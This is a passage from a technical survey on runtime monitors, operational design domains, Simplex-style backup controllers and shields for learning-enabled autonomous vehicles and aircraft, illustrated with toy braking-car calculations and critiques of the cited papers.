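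Some of this evidence is probabilistic, so the tool has to add up the risks. If tests show, with 97.5% confidence each, that the perception contract fails in at most 1% of runs and the braking contract in at most 0.5%, then the whole system fails in at most 1.5% of runs, with 95% confidence. This holds even if the two failures tend to occur together, as in heavy rain, because the probability that at least one occurs never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities.

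Vin and colleagues expect contracts to save work when a component changes, since the engineer has to retest only that component. This is clearly true for contracts with a proof, but for those with a measured failure rate it depends on the change. For example, a new controller that follows other cars more closely changes which distances the sensors have to measure, so the old failure rate for perception may no longer apply.

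The perception contract is also stricter than necessary. It requires an accurate distance throughout the run, but the toy car that starts at 17 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, can fail to detect it in 24 successive pictures and still stop. A test that counts every such run as a failure gives a valid but pessimistic bound on the risk. A weakest assumption would count only the runs in which the errors affect safety, but it would be much harder to compute for a system with continuous motion and three sensors.

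## Turning the domain into a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and raises an alarm when a condition fails or is about to fail. The monitor could use a validity domain as that condition by checking whether the current circumstances lie inside it. However, the values of all the variables that define the domain are rarely available while the system is running, and the alarm has to come early enough to prevent the violation.

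The toy braking model has both problems. Its domain is a set of pairs of speed and gap, but beyond 30 m only the camera can detect the obstacle. If the camera misses it, the car has no gap measurement to check against the domain, and these are the runs in which an alarm matters most. The car can still measure its own speed. If obstacles always appear at 30 m or more, any car below 15.5 m/s is safe regardless of the camera's output, because it can stop after the radar detects the obstacle, so a monitor can check v < 15.5 m/s. This check accepts 87% of the starts with gaps above 30 m, whereas 98% of them are safe with perfect perception. The 11% difference is the region of uncertainty, all of which the monitor has to reject because it can't detect when the camera is wrong.

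Now suppose the gap is known. At 17 m/s the car needs 36.1 m to stop. A monitor that only checks dist > 0 raises no alarm until impact, although the crash is certain once the gap falls to 36.1 m without braking. The monitor has to check d > v²/8 instead, which tests whether the car can still stop in time. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 8.5 m first, so the monitor has to raise the alarm at 44.6 m.

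### Sufficient, weak, monitorable and understandable

Seshia and colleagues propose introspective environment modelling, in which the designer looks for assumptions about the environment that the system itself can check, rather than trying to model everything around the system. Such an assumption should be sufficient, as weak as possible and efficient to monitor, and it should translate into an explanation that any human operator understands.

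These requirements conflict. The speed limit of 15.5 m/s is sufficient, easy to monitor and easy to explain, but it is stronger than necessary. A weaker assumption would be that the camera detects the obstacle in time, but the car can't check this. Precision and readability also conflict. An engineer could describe TaxiNet's validity domain with thousands of small boxes over the six scene values, but a pilot couldn't use that list.

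More information can relax an assumption, because the monitor has to reject fewer situations for lack of knowledge. In an example by Seshia and colleagues, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from every object. Besides measuring distance, it tracks traffic lights and the number and speed of nearby vehicles, and it estimates how their drivers intend to behave. The car can safely follow a cautious driver more closely, but if its estimate of the driver's intent is wrong, the assumption is no longer sufficient.

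In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) show how missing information limits a monitor. For each true run up to now, the risk is the probability of a violation within the next h steps. The monitor receives only observations, and many true runs can produce the same ones. The monitor with the smallest mean squared error, which they call the ideal monitor, therefore returns the average risk over these runs, weighted by their probability.

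Even an ideal monitor can be badly wrong about a single run. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead 1% of the time. The camera reports "clear" for 20% of obstacles and always reports "clear" when the road is empty. After such a report, the probability of an obstacle is 0.002/(0.002 + 0.99), or about 0.2%. If every missed obstacle leads to a crash, the ideal monitor returns a risk of 0.2% both on an empty road and just before a crash. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases without another observation.

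A cautious monitor never returns a lower risk than the ideal one. Skurka and colleagues build one from a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves at random between unobserved states that produce the observations. They store each transition probability as an interval and compute the risk using the values in the intervals that make it highest. In the example, if the camera's miss rate could be anything from 10% to 40%, the cautious risk is 0.4%. The computation time grows only polynomially with the length of the observation sequence. But the monitor is cautious only if the true probabilities lie inside the learned intervals, and the engineer has to supply the states and possible transitions.

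### Operational design domains

Engineers in the car and aviation industries already write down operating conditions as an operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) traces the term to automotive safety, where it means the conditions under which an automated driving system is intended to operate safely. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applies the term to a single machine-learning component, to mean the conditions under which the component "is specifically designed to function as intended".

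Both definitions rest on the designers' intentions, which may be too optimistic. An engineer might declare that the toy car is meant for speeds up to 14 m/s and gaps of at least 20 m. At 14 m/s the car needs 24.5 m to stop, so this ODD includes starts that end in collisions. With a limit of 12 m/s, every start in the ODD is safe with perfect perception, but the ODD excludes some safe starts, such as 14 m/s with a gap of 50 m. For safety, an ODD should be an inner approximation of the validity domain, and computing the domain is a way to test a declared ODD.

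Some researchers define the ODD differently. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) define it as the conditions under which using the learned components does not endanger the system. An ODD in this sense is almost a validity domain, and no one can set it simply by declaring it.

An ODD may describe either the whole system's surroundings or the component's inputs. For TaxiNet's afternoon failures, "clear sky, early afternoon" is a condition on the surroundings, and "shadow in the frame" is a condition on the image. Dario and colleagues note that boundaries drawn at these two levels do not always match. For example, the sky can be clear at noon with no shadow in the frame.

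### Mining a readable condition from simulations

An engineer who can simulate the system but has no formula for its domain can have an algorithm look for one. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, search for an STL formula that describes the safe input signals:

1. Simulate random input signals and mark each as good or bad, depending on whether the output meets the requirement.
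2. Take a formula with blanks, such as G_[a,b] (x < c), starting with the shortest.
3. Fill the blanks with a few sets of values (4 to 10 were enough) and compute each signal's robustness value for each set.
4. Train a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to separate good signals from bad ones by these robustness values.
5. Translate the tree into STL. The robustness value of G(x < 40) exceeds 3 exactly when x always stays below 37, so every question in the tree is itself a formula.
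6. If the result classifies the signals accurately, search for an input that satisfies it but still leads to a violation. Add any such input to the bad signals and repeat. If the accuracy is too low, try the next formula.

Robustness values matter here because an ordinary decision tree splits on signal values at single moments. Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested one on pairs of signals in which the second was a delayed copy of the first, with a short delay in one class and a long delay in the other. The tree grew to 179 nodes and did no better than guessing, although one short STL formula separates the classes.

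They mined conditions for three models:

| Model | Requirement | Mined condition on the inputs | Test accuracy | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator built for the test | output between −1 and 1 | whenever u₁ is negative, u₂ stays at or above zero for 5 s | 100% | 6,084 s |
| Automatic transmission | at most 4,500 rpm and 120 mph | throttle below 40.4 from time 240 to 480 | 98% | 28 s |
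| Fuel control | air-to-fuel ratio close to its nominal value | throttle angle below 61.2 from time 0 to 100 | 100% | 13 s |

The oscillator is the most informative case because its designers know the true condition. It misbehaves only if u₂ becomes negative within 3 s of u₁, so the mined condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that the training signals had no delays between 3 and 5 s. An accuracy of 100% therefore doesn't show that a mined condition is the weakest sufficient one.

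For the transmission, the condition classifies 98% of the 300 test signals correctly and misclassifies six. If even one of those six satisfies the condition but breaks the requirement, the condition does not guarantee that the requirement holds. The search in step 6 can find such a signal, but it can't prove that none exists.

### Adding a proof

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this last search with a proof. Its tool, EPIcuRus, learns a condition from tests that passed or failed. A model checker then tries to prove that the model meets the requirement for every input the condition allows. If the proof fails, EPIcuRus generates more tests and tries again.

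They also replace the decision tree with genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas and combines and mutates the best ones over many generations. The earlier version's trees could compare only one variable at a time with a constant, whereas these formulas can do arithmetic on several variables. In the toy model, this arithmetic lets a safe condition cover more of the starting points. The largest safe rectangle, with v below 12.6 m/s and d above 20 m, covers 47% of them. The condition d > 2.25v, which is also sufficient for safety at every speed up to 17.9 m/s, covers 66%. The exact condition, d > v²/8, covers 78%.

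Gaaloul and colleagues compared the method with decision trees and random search on 32 combinations of a requirement and a type of input signal. Most of the combinations came from models published by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. They ran each method 100 times per combination, and each run lasted an hour.

| | Genetic programming | Decision trees | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations with at least one proven condition | 31 | 26 | 22 |
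| Share of all runs that gave a proven condition | 47.9% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| Average share of inputs the condition allows | about 50% | about 30% | about 42% |

Genetic programming clearly finds weaker conditions and handles more kinds of requirement than the other methods, but it is no more reliable in a single one-hour run. It sometimes weakens a condition too far. For one requirement on a model of two water tanks, it allowed values up to 0.5855 when the provable limit was about 0.58.

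The conflict was sharper for the attitude control of a real satellite, ESAIL. The engineers' condition had ten terms combining rotation speeds with reaction-wheel momentum. In 100 runs of five hours each, EPIcuRus found the two dominant terms in 59 to 88 runs, depending on the term and the side of the inequality. Their coefficients were often far off, and the model checker couldn't prove any of the 100 conditions because the expressions were too complex. When Gaaloul and colleagues gave priority to proof, the tool produced a simpler, stronger condition in about six hours. Engineers found it useful, but it permitted less than the satellite could handle.

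None of the 19 requirements in this study came from a model with a neural network, although the benchmark includes a small one. Such proofs are infeasible for a system with a camera. The alternatives are to monitor the network's outputs against a weakest assumption, as Păsăreanu and colleagues propose, or to learn a monitor without a proof.

### How VerifAI learns a monitor

Torfah and colleagues take the second route. They turn VerifAI's table of simulated runs into training data for a monitor:

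1. Keep only what the real system can measure reliably. The simulator records the aircraft's true offset, for instance, but the aircraft doesn't know it. They also advise against using the camera pictures or the network's output, because the monitor is supposed to detect when those are unreliable.
2. Cut each run into windows of fixed length that can start at any moment. Otherwise the monitor may depend on how the simulations happened to begin, or on events that no longer matter.
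3. Label each window by what happens after it. The prediction horizon is the number of steps between the end of the window and the outcome to predict, and it should be long enough for the backup to act.
4. Resolve contradictions, where identical windows have different labels.
5. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the window.

Contradictions are unavoidable after the first step, because runs that differ only in an unmeasured variable produce identical windows. Suppose ten runs share a window and three of them end in a violation. A conservative rule labels the window as dangerous, so the monitor raises an alarm each time, and seven alarms in ten are unnecessary. Torfah and colleagues mention averaging the robustness values as an alternative. If the seven safe runs have the value 1 and the three violations −2, the average is 0.1, and the window counts as safe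 despite a 30% risk. It seems better to keep the proportion of runs that end in a violation. An alarm is then worthwhile if a missed violation is more than 7/3 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Two monitors for TaxiNet

To learn monitors for TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations in which the aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. They chose a prediction horizon of five steps and labelled a window as safe if the requirement held in at least eight of the ten steps after the horizon. So the label of a window that ends at step 20 depends on steps 26 to 35. The label ignores brief excursions, but it also ignores everything that happens in steps 21 to 25.

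Torfah and colleagues considered algorithms that reproduce the training data exactly, but these handle noise and large numbers of possible inputs badly. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and a yes-or-no flag for skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. All of these except the flag stay fixed during a run, so 500 simulations can cover at most 500 of the 3,072 fixed combinations. The monitor has to generalise, so they learned decision trees, weighting the errors to make missing an aircraft leaving the runway worse than raising a false alarm.

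The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's initial configuration. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm under clear skies, and far fewer under heavy cloud. This pattern is consistent with the shadow that Fremont and colleagues had found by hand, but the algorithm found it without anyone inspecting the images. Because the monitor's inputs don't change during a run, it works more like a check before departure than a warning system.

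In many simulations with the first monitor, the aircraft still left the runway near the markings at 1,000 feet (about 300 m), where a long stretch of black skid marks covers the white centreline. The second monitor therefore also received the skid-mark flag, in windows of ten steps. It raised an alarm after ten steps on the marks. A substitute for a human pilot then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended.

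The tyre mark that Fremont and colleagues tested made almost no difference. Length probably explains the contrast, since an aircraft can recover from a short patch. A monitor with a one-step window couldn't distinguish a short patch from a long one.

The two monitors show that the method can recover known causes and that a missing input can leave a whole class of failures undetected. Their performance is less clear, because Torfah and colleagues illustrate them with example runs and give no rates of missed or false alarms. The simulator also supplies the skid-mark flag directly. On a real runway, the flag would have to come from a survey or another sensor, because the camera is the component that may be failing.

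### Improving a monitor with its own mistakes

Torfah and colleagues found the second monitor's extra input by watching the first one fail. Torfah and Seshia automate part of this process with counterexample-guided refinement, which they evaluated on an autonomous driving case study. The algorithm learns a candidate monitor, tests it on further simulations, and adds the runs it misclassified to the training data. A conformance test determines when the monitor agrees closely enough with the system's actual behaviour.

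Such a test can use the same rule as a test of the system, 299 clean random runs, with a missed violation counting as a failure. But repeating the test after every refinement weakens the 95% confidence. With ten rounds, the chance that an inadequate monitor passes at least once can reach 40%. Allowing only a 0.5% chance of error in each round restores the original confidence but requires 528 clean runs per round.

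Refinement can't compensate for a missing input. If two runs produce the same observations and only one ends in a violation, more runs of either kind will only make it clearer that those observations don't determine the outcome.

Learning a model of the system first, as Skurka and colleagues do, may use the data better than learning verdicts directly. They report that, on autonomy benchmarks, monitors derived from a learned Markov model reached a level of safety and accuracy that model-free monitors couldn't match with the same amount of data. Part of this advantage comes from the list of states and possible transitions, which the engineer supplies and the model-free methods don't have.

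### Missed alarms and false alarms when violations are rare

TaxiNet failed so often that almost any reasonable monitor would have caught many failures. A system fit for use rarely fails, which makes it much harder to monitor.

Suppose that one window in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning that it precedes a violation. The monitor's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for safe windows and 3 for dangerous ones. This is a good monitor, since a typical dangerous window scores higher than 99.9% of safe ones. The table shows what happens in 100,000 windows, of which 100 are dangerous.

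| Alarm above a score of | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 6,674 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 2,273 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 4 | 84 | 3 | 83% |

No threshold gives both few misses and few false alarms. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 1.5 minimizes total harm, but nearly 99% of its alarms are false. With one window per second, the monitor raises a false alarm every 15 seconds.

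Whether this is acceptable depends on whether a person or an automatic backup receives the alarm. Torfah and colleagues warn that people start to disregard a monitor that raises many alarms. They therefore argue against monitors that never miss a violation and recommend allowing both false alarms and misses, with a heavier penalty for misses. An automatic backup responds to every alarm, but a car that brakes every 15 seconds is useless and may cause accidents.

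Accuracy is a poor measure here. A monitor that never raises an alarm is correct on 99.9% of the windows, while the one with a threshold of 1.5 is correct on only 93%.

Rare violations also complicate training. If one run in 1,000 has a violation, 500 random simulations would most likely contain none. An engineer can add failures found by a search, as Torfah and colleagues suggest, but violations are then far too common in the training data. If half of the training windows are dangerous and the monitor returns a risk of 80%, the evidence has raised the odds of a violation fourfold. At the true rate of one in 1,000, the same evidence gives a risk of only 0.4%. The engineer has to correct the risk for the true rate before comparing it with a threshold.

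### Monitors that choose among several controllers

If one controller handles a situation badly but another can handle it, a monitor can switch controllers instead of rejecting the situation. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, consider a car with several neural-network controllers trained on different data. Their monitor uses the context, such as the weather, the time of day and the distance to the car ahead, to select the controller least likely to violate the specification. If none is reliable enough, the monitor switches to a slow but safe backup.

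They learn this choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns by trial which option is best in each context. For each controller c, they assume that the probability of a violation in context ξ is σ(θ_c · ξ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and θ_c is a list of unknown weights. In each round, the algorithm simulates the combination of context and controller for which its estimate is most uncertain, then updates the weights.

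The guarantee bounds regret, the largest difference, over all contexts, between the violation probability of the chosen controller and that of the best one. After T rounds, regret is at most of order √(log(T)²/T). Going from 1,000 to 4,000 rounds reduces this bound by about 40%.

The result only compares controllers with one another, although Luque-Cerpa and colleagues describe it as a safety guarantee. If the best controller in fog fails in half of all runs, a monitor with no regret fails just as often unless it calls the backup.

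The logistic formula is restrictive too. If the time of day enters as a single number, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall during the day. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and early afternoon but well at noon, so the formula would not fit its performance. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues point out that a neural network can transform the context first, but the engineer then has to find a transformation for which the formula holds.

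They tested the monitors in the driving simulator CARLA, in a lane-keeping task with 140 contexts and a busier urban scenario with 700. The first comparison used 15 controllers, each specialised in one kind of context, that together covered every context in the test. Averaging their outputs caused violations in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the urban ones. Selecting one controller by context, without using the backup, raised the share of runs without a violation by around 30%, apparently in percentage points. When the monitor was allowed to call the backup unnecessarily up to 30% of the time, that share reached 80% for lane keeping and 70% in the urban scenario.

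That is a large improvement, but a violation in one run in five is far from safe. If the backup is as safe as intended, each of these violations happened because the monitor accepted a controller it should have rejected.

The monitor's advantage over averaging depended on the controllers being specialised. When all 15 had been trained on every kind of context, averaging was slightly better for lane keeping unless the monitor was allowed to call the backup with a false-alarm rate of 10% or more. Part of the monitor's lead in these comparisons therefore comes from having a backup, which averaging lacks.

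The choice of training contexts also mattered. In the urban scenario, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues compared the logistic monitor with a neural-network monitor trained on random contexts. The neural network achieved more clean runs than the logistic monitor only at a strict enough threshold, where about 47% of its switches to the backup were false alarms by their measure, compared with 0% for the logistic monitor. The simpler logistic monitor is also faster, taking 4.5 microseconds per decision instead of 205.

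These monitors use only the current context and do not predict how it will change, so a car approaching a tunnel would switch controllers only after entering it. The simulator also supplied the exact weather and distances, which a real car has to estimate.

### Conditions unlike the training data

A decision tree classifies any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. If TaxiNet's monitor was trained only on time, clouds, rain and skid marks, its output is the same whether or not there is snow on the runway.

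Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by evaluating the 15 specialised controllers in contexts that none of them had been trained for. Every method violated the specification in more than half of the runs. Without the backup, the contextual monitor was no better than a mixture of experts (a neural network that decides how much weight each controller gets), and it was slightly worse for lane keeping.

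With the backup, the monitor outperformed the mixture of experts at a false-alarm rate of only 5%. At a 30% false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs rose by up to 30% for lane keeping and 20% in the urban scenario. The monitor's low confidence in all the controllers was therefore useful information. But the monitor had been trained on these contexts, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work in conditions that were unfamiliar to the monitor as well as the controllers.

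Many machine-learning researchers try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly, by measuring how far an image or the network's internal values are from those seen in training. Dario and colleagues distinguish this approach, out-of-distribution monitoring, from ODD monitoring and from out-of-model-scope monitoring, which is meant to detect inputs the network will get wrong. The table shows how the three kinds apply to TaxiNet and adds the learned monitor.

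| Monitor | What it checks | Example it could detect | Example it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Declared operating conditions | Taxiing at night with a system declared for daytime | A clear afternoon, if the declaration allows it |
| Out-of-distribution | Similarity to the training images | Snow on the runway | An error on a familiar-looking picture |
| Out-of-model-scope | Signs that the network's output is wrong | Neuron values typical of errors | A wrong output with normal-looking neuron values |
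| Learned from closed-loop runs | Conditions that tend to precede a violation | A clear afternoon or a long skid mark | A condition that the simulations left out |

Dario and colleagues stress that unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error, because networks can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Error is also a rough proxy for danger, since many wrong outputs don't affect the vehicle.

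For this reason, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends monitoring both the components and the whole system and combining the results. The system can then ignore a misclassification that doesn't affect control and switch to a simpler controller for one that does. A validity domain helps distinguish these cases. Suppose an out-of-distribution monitor raises an alarm in the toy car, on a road where obstacles always appear at 30 m or more. At 12 m/s the car can ignore the alarm because it can stop in time using radar alone, but at 17 m/s it has to slow down before confirming whether anything is ahead.

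## Shields and backup controllers that act when the system leaves the domain

An alarm prevents a violation only if another part of the system acts on it in time. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller, such as one with a neural network, normally runs the system, and a simpler backup can take over at any time. A decision module, which is a monitor like those in the previous section, switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as combining the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

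With this architecture, engineers need to verify only the backup and the switch, not the network. In the toy braking model, the backup can rely on the radar and the brakes, whose equations are known. Reachability tools, which fail when applied to the camera, can therefore analyse the backup.

### When a switch still works

Let B be the set of states from which the backup keeps the system safe. B is itself a validity domain, for a system that the backup controls from the start. Let δ be the longest possible time between a change in the system's state and the moment when the backup's response takes effect. It includes the wait for the next check, the computation and the reaction of the brakes. If the system is in state s, switching is sure to work if

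Reach(s, δ) ⊆ B

where Reach(s, δ) contains every state the system can reach within δ while the complex controller is still in charge. The decision module has to switch before this condition fails.

So far, the toy car's radar has triggered the ordinary brakes, which slow the car by 4 m/s². Suppose it instead triggers a backup controller that brakes at 8 m/s². At the top speed of 17.9 m/s, the car needs 17.9²/16 = 20.0 m to stop, plus the distance it covers during the delay. The table shows what happens to cars that start more than 30 m from the obstacle.

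| Response to radar contact at 30 m | Road needed at 17.9 m/s | Speeds at which a missed obstacle causes a crash | Region of uncertainty (share of all starts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brakes, no delay | 40.1 m | from 15.5 m/s | 5.6% |
| Backup after 0.5 s | 29.0 m | none | none |
| Backup after 0.6 s | 30.8 m | from 17.6 m/s | 0.8% |
| Backup after 0.5 s on a wet road (6 m/s²) | 35.7 m | from 16.2 m/s | 4.7% |

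With a delay of 0.5 s and the same network, the region of uncertainty disappears, so the camera's errors can no longer cause a crash. The longest delay with this result is 0.56 s, so adding a tenth of a second would make such a crash possible again. The last row shows that the backup has its own operating conditions, so an engineer who computed B for a dry road can't rely on it in the rain.

Leaving the validity domain is a reason to switch to the backup controller, but switching may not work. With ordinary braking, a car at 17.9 m/s leaves the domain when the gap to an obstacle falls to 40.1 m. A stronger backup can still stop the car if the switch comes when the gap is 29.0 m, so an alarm at the boundary leaves 11 m to spare. If the backup braked no harder than the ordinary controller, any delay after that alarm would lead to a crash. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of the car, the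 alarm is correct, but the backup can't prevent the collision and only reduces the speed at impact to 12 m/s.

A human backup makes δ much longer. Torfah and colleagues suggest that a safe controller for TaxiNet could stop the aircraft or ask a person to intervene. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s at 30 degrees to the centreline moves away from it at 2.5 m/s. If the pilot needs three seconds to take over, the aircraft drifts 7.5 m, most of the 10 m between the centreline and the runway's edge in Chakraborty and Bansal's model.

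### Handing control back

If a decision module never returns control, the learned controller is useless after the first alarm. But if it returns control as soon as the switching condition allows, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. Suppose the backup takes over the toy car at 17.9 m/s, 29.0 m from the obstacle. After braking for a quarter of a second, the car is moving at 15.9 m/s with a gap of 24.8 m, and it needs 23.7 m to stop, including the distance it travels during the 0.5 s delay. The condition holds again, so the learned controller regains control while the car is still heading for the obstacle.

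*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, avoids this with two sets of states. The programmer provides an advanced controller, a safe controller, a time interval Δ, a set φ_safe that the system must not leave, and a smaller set φ_safer inside it. The compiler uses these to generate the decision module. The module decides when to switch controllers using the set of states the system could reach within a given time under any controller, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves.

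Such a module is sound only if the safe controller can keep the system in φ_safe from every state in φ_safe. In the toy model, dist > 0 is therefore too weak, and φ_safe has to be the set of states with dist > v²/16. If the module checks the state every Δ seconds and a switch takes up to Δ to have an effect, the learned controller may stay in control for up to 2Δ after a check that doesn't trigger a switch. The module therefore has to switch unless every state reachable within 2Δ lies in φ_safe. With Δ = 0.25 s, this gives the 0.5 s delay in the table.

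The smaller set φ_safer determines when control returns. For the toy car, an engineer might require enough room to drive on for another two seconds and still stop, which means dist > 2v + v²/16. After the switch at 29.0 m, the backup slows the car to 4.5 m/s before it hands back control, about 10 m from the obstacle. If the camera still misses the obstacle, the backup takes over again at low speed. The backup must also be able to bring the system into φ_safer. If it can't, the system remains safe but never resumes its task.

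*SOTER on ROS* (2020) implements the framework on the Robot Operating System, a widely used software platform on which a robot's components exchange messages without a common clock. A late message extends the delay, so Δ has to allow for it. The paper describes the decision module as a certified monitor that observes the robot's state and is guaranteed to detect faults. This guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor observes the state. The toy car's backup works because its radar never fails, but TaxiNet has no second sensor to measure the offset from the centreline.

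### A shield as the solution of a game

A shield works on single actions instead of whole controllers. Before each step, it blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation and leaves the rest unchanged. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues defined the problem of constructing shields automatically in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) and tested their solution on hardware designs. They expected the approach to scale because a complex system tends to have only a few critical properties, which are easy to specify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied shields to controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

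A common method of constructing a shield treats the problem as a game. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the standard form. In each turn, the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the states the action can lead to. The controller wins if the system never violates the requirement.

Consider a car on a road divided into cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step, the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the car moves that many cells. If it moves at all, the environment may make it slip one cell further. A gap of zero or less is a collision. The algorithm works backwards, like backward reachability:

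1. Remove every state in which each action may cause a collision at once. At speed 2, even braking can move the car two cells, so gaps of 1 and 2 go. At speed 3, gaps of 1 to 3 go.
2. Remove every state in which each action may lead to a removed state. At speed 3 with a gap of 5, braking and a slip leave a gap of 2 at speed 2, which step 1 removed. A gap of 4 goes for the same reason.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. Here the next round removes nothing.

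The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can avoid a collision whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in this region.

| Current speed | Smallest gap in the winning region | Smallest gap at which the shield allows keeping the speed | Smallest gap at which it allows speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
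| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | already at top speed |

At speed 2 with a gap of 5, for example, the car can only brake. With a gap of 6 it may also keep its speed, and with a gap of 10 it may take any action. Cano and colleagues call such a shield maximally permissive because it blocks only those actions after which it could no longer guarantee safety.

The winning region serves the same purpose as a validity domain, but it contains every state from which some controller could guarantee safety, while a validity domain belongs to a particular controller. The winning region therefore includes the set B for every possible backup. A Simplex switch based on a weak backup has to intervene earlier than a shield, which can use the best action in each state.

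The requirement may also limit how hard the car brakes, to prevent injuries. Such a limit shrinks the winning region, since the shield can no longer rely on emergency braking. If the state contains only the position, the shield also has to remember past positions, because acceleration depends on three successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that remembering k past states is necessary and sufficient for a limit on the k-th derivative of position. The standard construction stores k + 1. For a limit on acceleration and a road with 100 cells, storing one fewer state reduces the number of histories from a million to 10,000. But the number still grows exponentially with k, and a game with several continuous variables has the same grid problem as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

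### Conformal shields

All of this requires the shield to have the correct state. If the car is at speed 2 with a gap of 5 and the network estimates the gap as 6, the shield allows the car to keep its speed. A slip then leaves the car outside the winning region, where no later action can guarantee safety.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) has the network return a set of states instead of one. It uses conformal prediction, the method Fan and colleagues used to measure a surrogate model's error, to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. If the set contains gaps of 5, 6 and 7 at speed 2, the car has to brake because the shield requires braking at a gap of 5. The method needs only images labelled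 with the true state, not a model of how the camera produces images.

Their underlying shield works with probabilities, because wind or faulty actuators can change the effect of a command. For each state and action, it computes the lowest probability of a violation within the next n steps that any later choice of actions could achieve. It allows the action if this probability is at most λ. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, if the shield knows the true state, the probability of a violation within n′ steps is at most

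1 − (1 − λ)^n′

The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state and never reaches a stuck state, where the shield allows no action. The winning region of the game above excludes stuck states by construction, but a shield with a limited lookahead doesn't. Suppose the shield for the car on cells only checks that the next step can't cause a collision. At speed 3 with a gap of 9, it lets the car keep its speed. After a slip, the gap is 5, and the shield allows braking. The car brakes but slips again, which leaves it at speed 2 with a gap of 2, where the shield allows no action.

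The bound is weak for the tested settings. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value tested, it permits a violation in 96% of 30-step runs. It also doesn't apply to the conformal shield, which has no access to the true state. The paper's abstract offers "run-time safety guarantees" under perception errors, but the main text leaves the proof of even a single-action guarantee to future work. The proof is difficult because the calibration images come from unshielded runs with random actions. A shielded aircraft visits other states, so the 95% coverage may not hold for it. Even if it held at each step, the set would have only a 21% chance of containing the true state at all 30 steps, assuming independent errors.

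Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that follows the centreline of a taxiway, using 5,500 camera images and 15 combinations of position and heading. At higher confidence levels, the robot failed less often but got stuck more often, because the sets were larger. At 95% confidence, it completed more runs than it did with an ordinary shield that treated the network's output as correct. At 99% and 99.5%, it completed fewer, because the ordinary shield always allowed at least one action.

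### Shields that remember earlier reports

A conformal set contains no probabilities and ignores everything the network reported earlier. A state that is almost certainly wrong can therefore block an action just as effectively as the most likely one. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use both kinds of information. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the controller receives reports about the state but never the state itself. Their shield works as follows:

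1. For each true state and each possible report, use labelled data to compute a confidence interval for the probability of that report.
2. Maintain a set of beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every state.
3. After each action and report, update every belief in the set with Bayes' rule, using all the report probabilities that the intervals permit. The exact result is too complicated to store, so the shield computes an upper and a lower bound on the probability of each state.
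4. Allow an action only if, for every belief within these bounds, a shield that knew the true state would allow it with probability at least β.

They illustrate this with two states that don't change. The current beliefs give state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the new probability of state 1 is

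0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and in the best case it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it with β = 0.5 and blocks it with β = 0.6. A second report of the same kind would raise the lower bound to 0.67, and the shield would then allow the action with β = 0.6 too.

The method is most vulnerable at this second update, because the update treats the network's errors as independent. If the same shadow causes two errors in a row, the shield's confidence increases without any new information.

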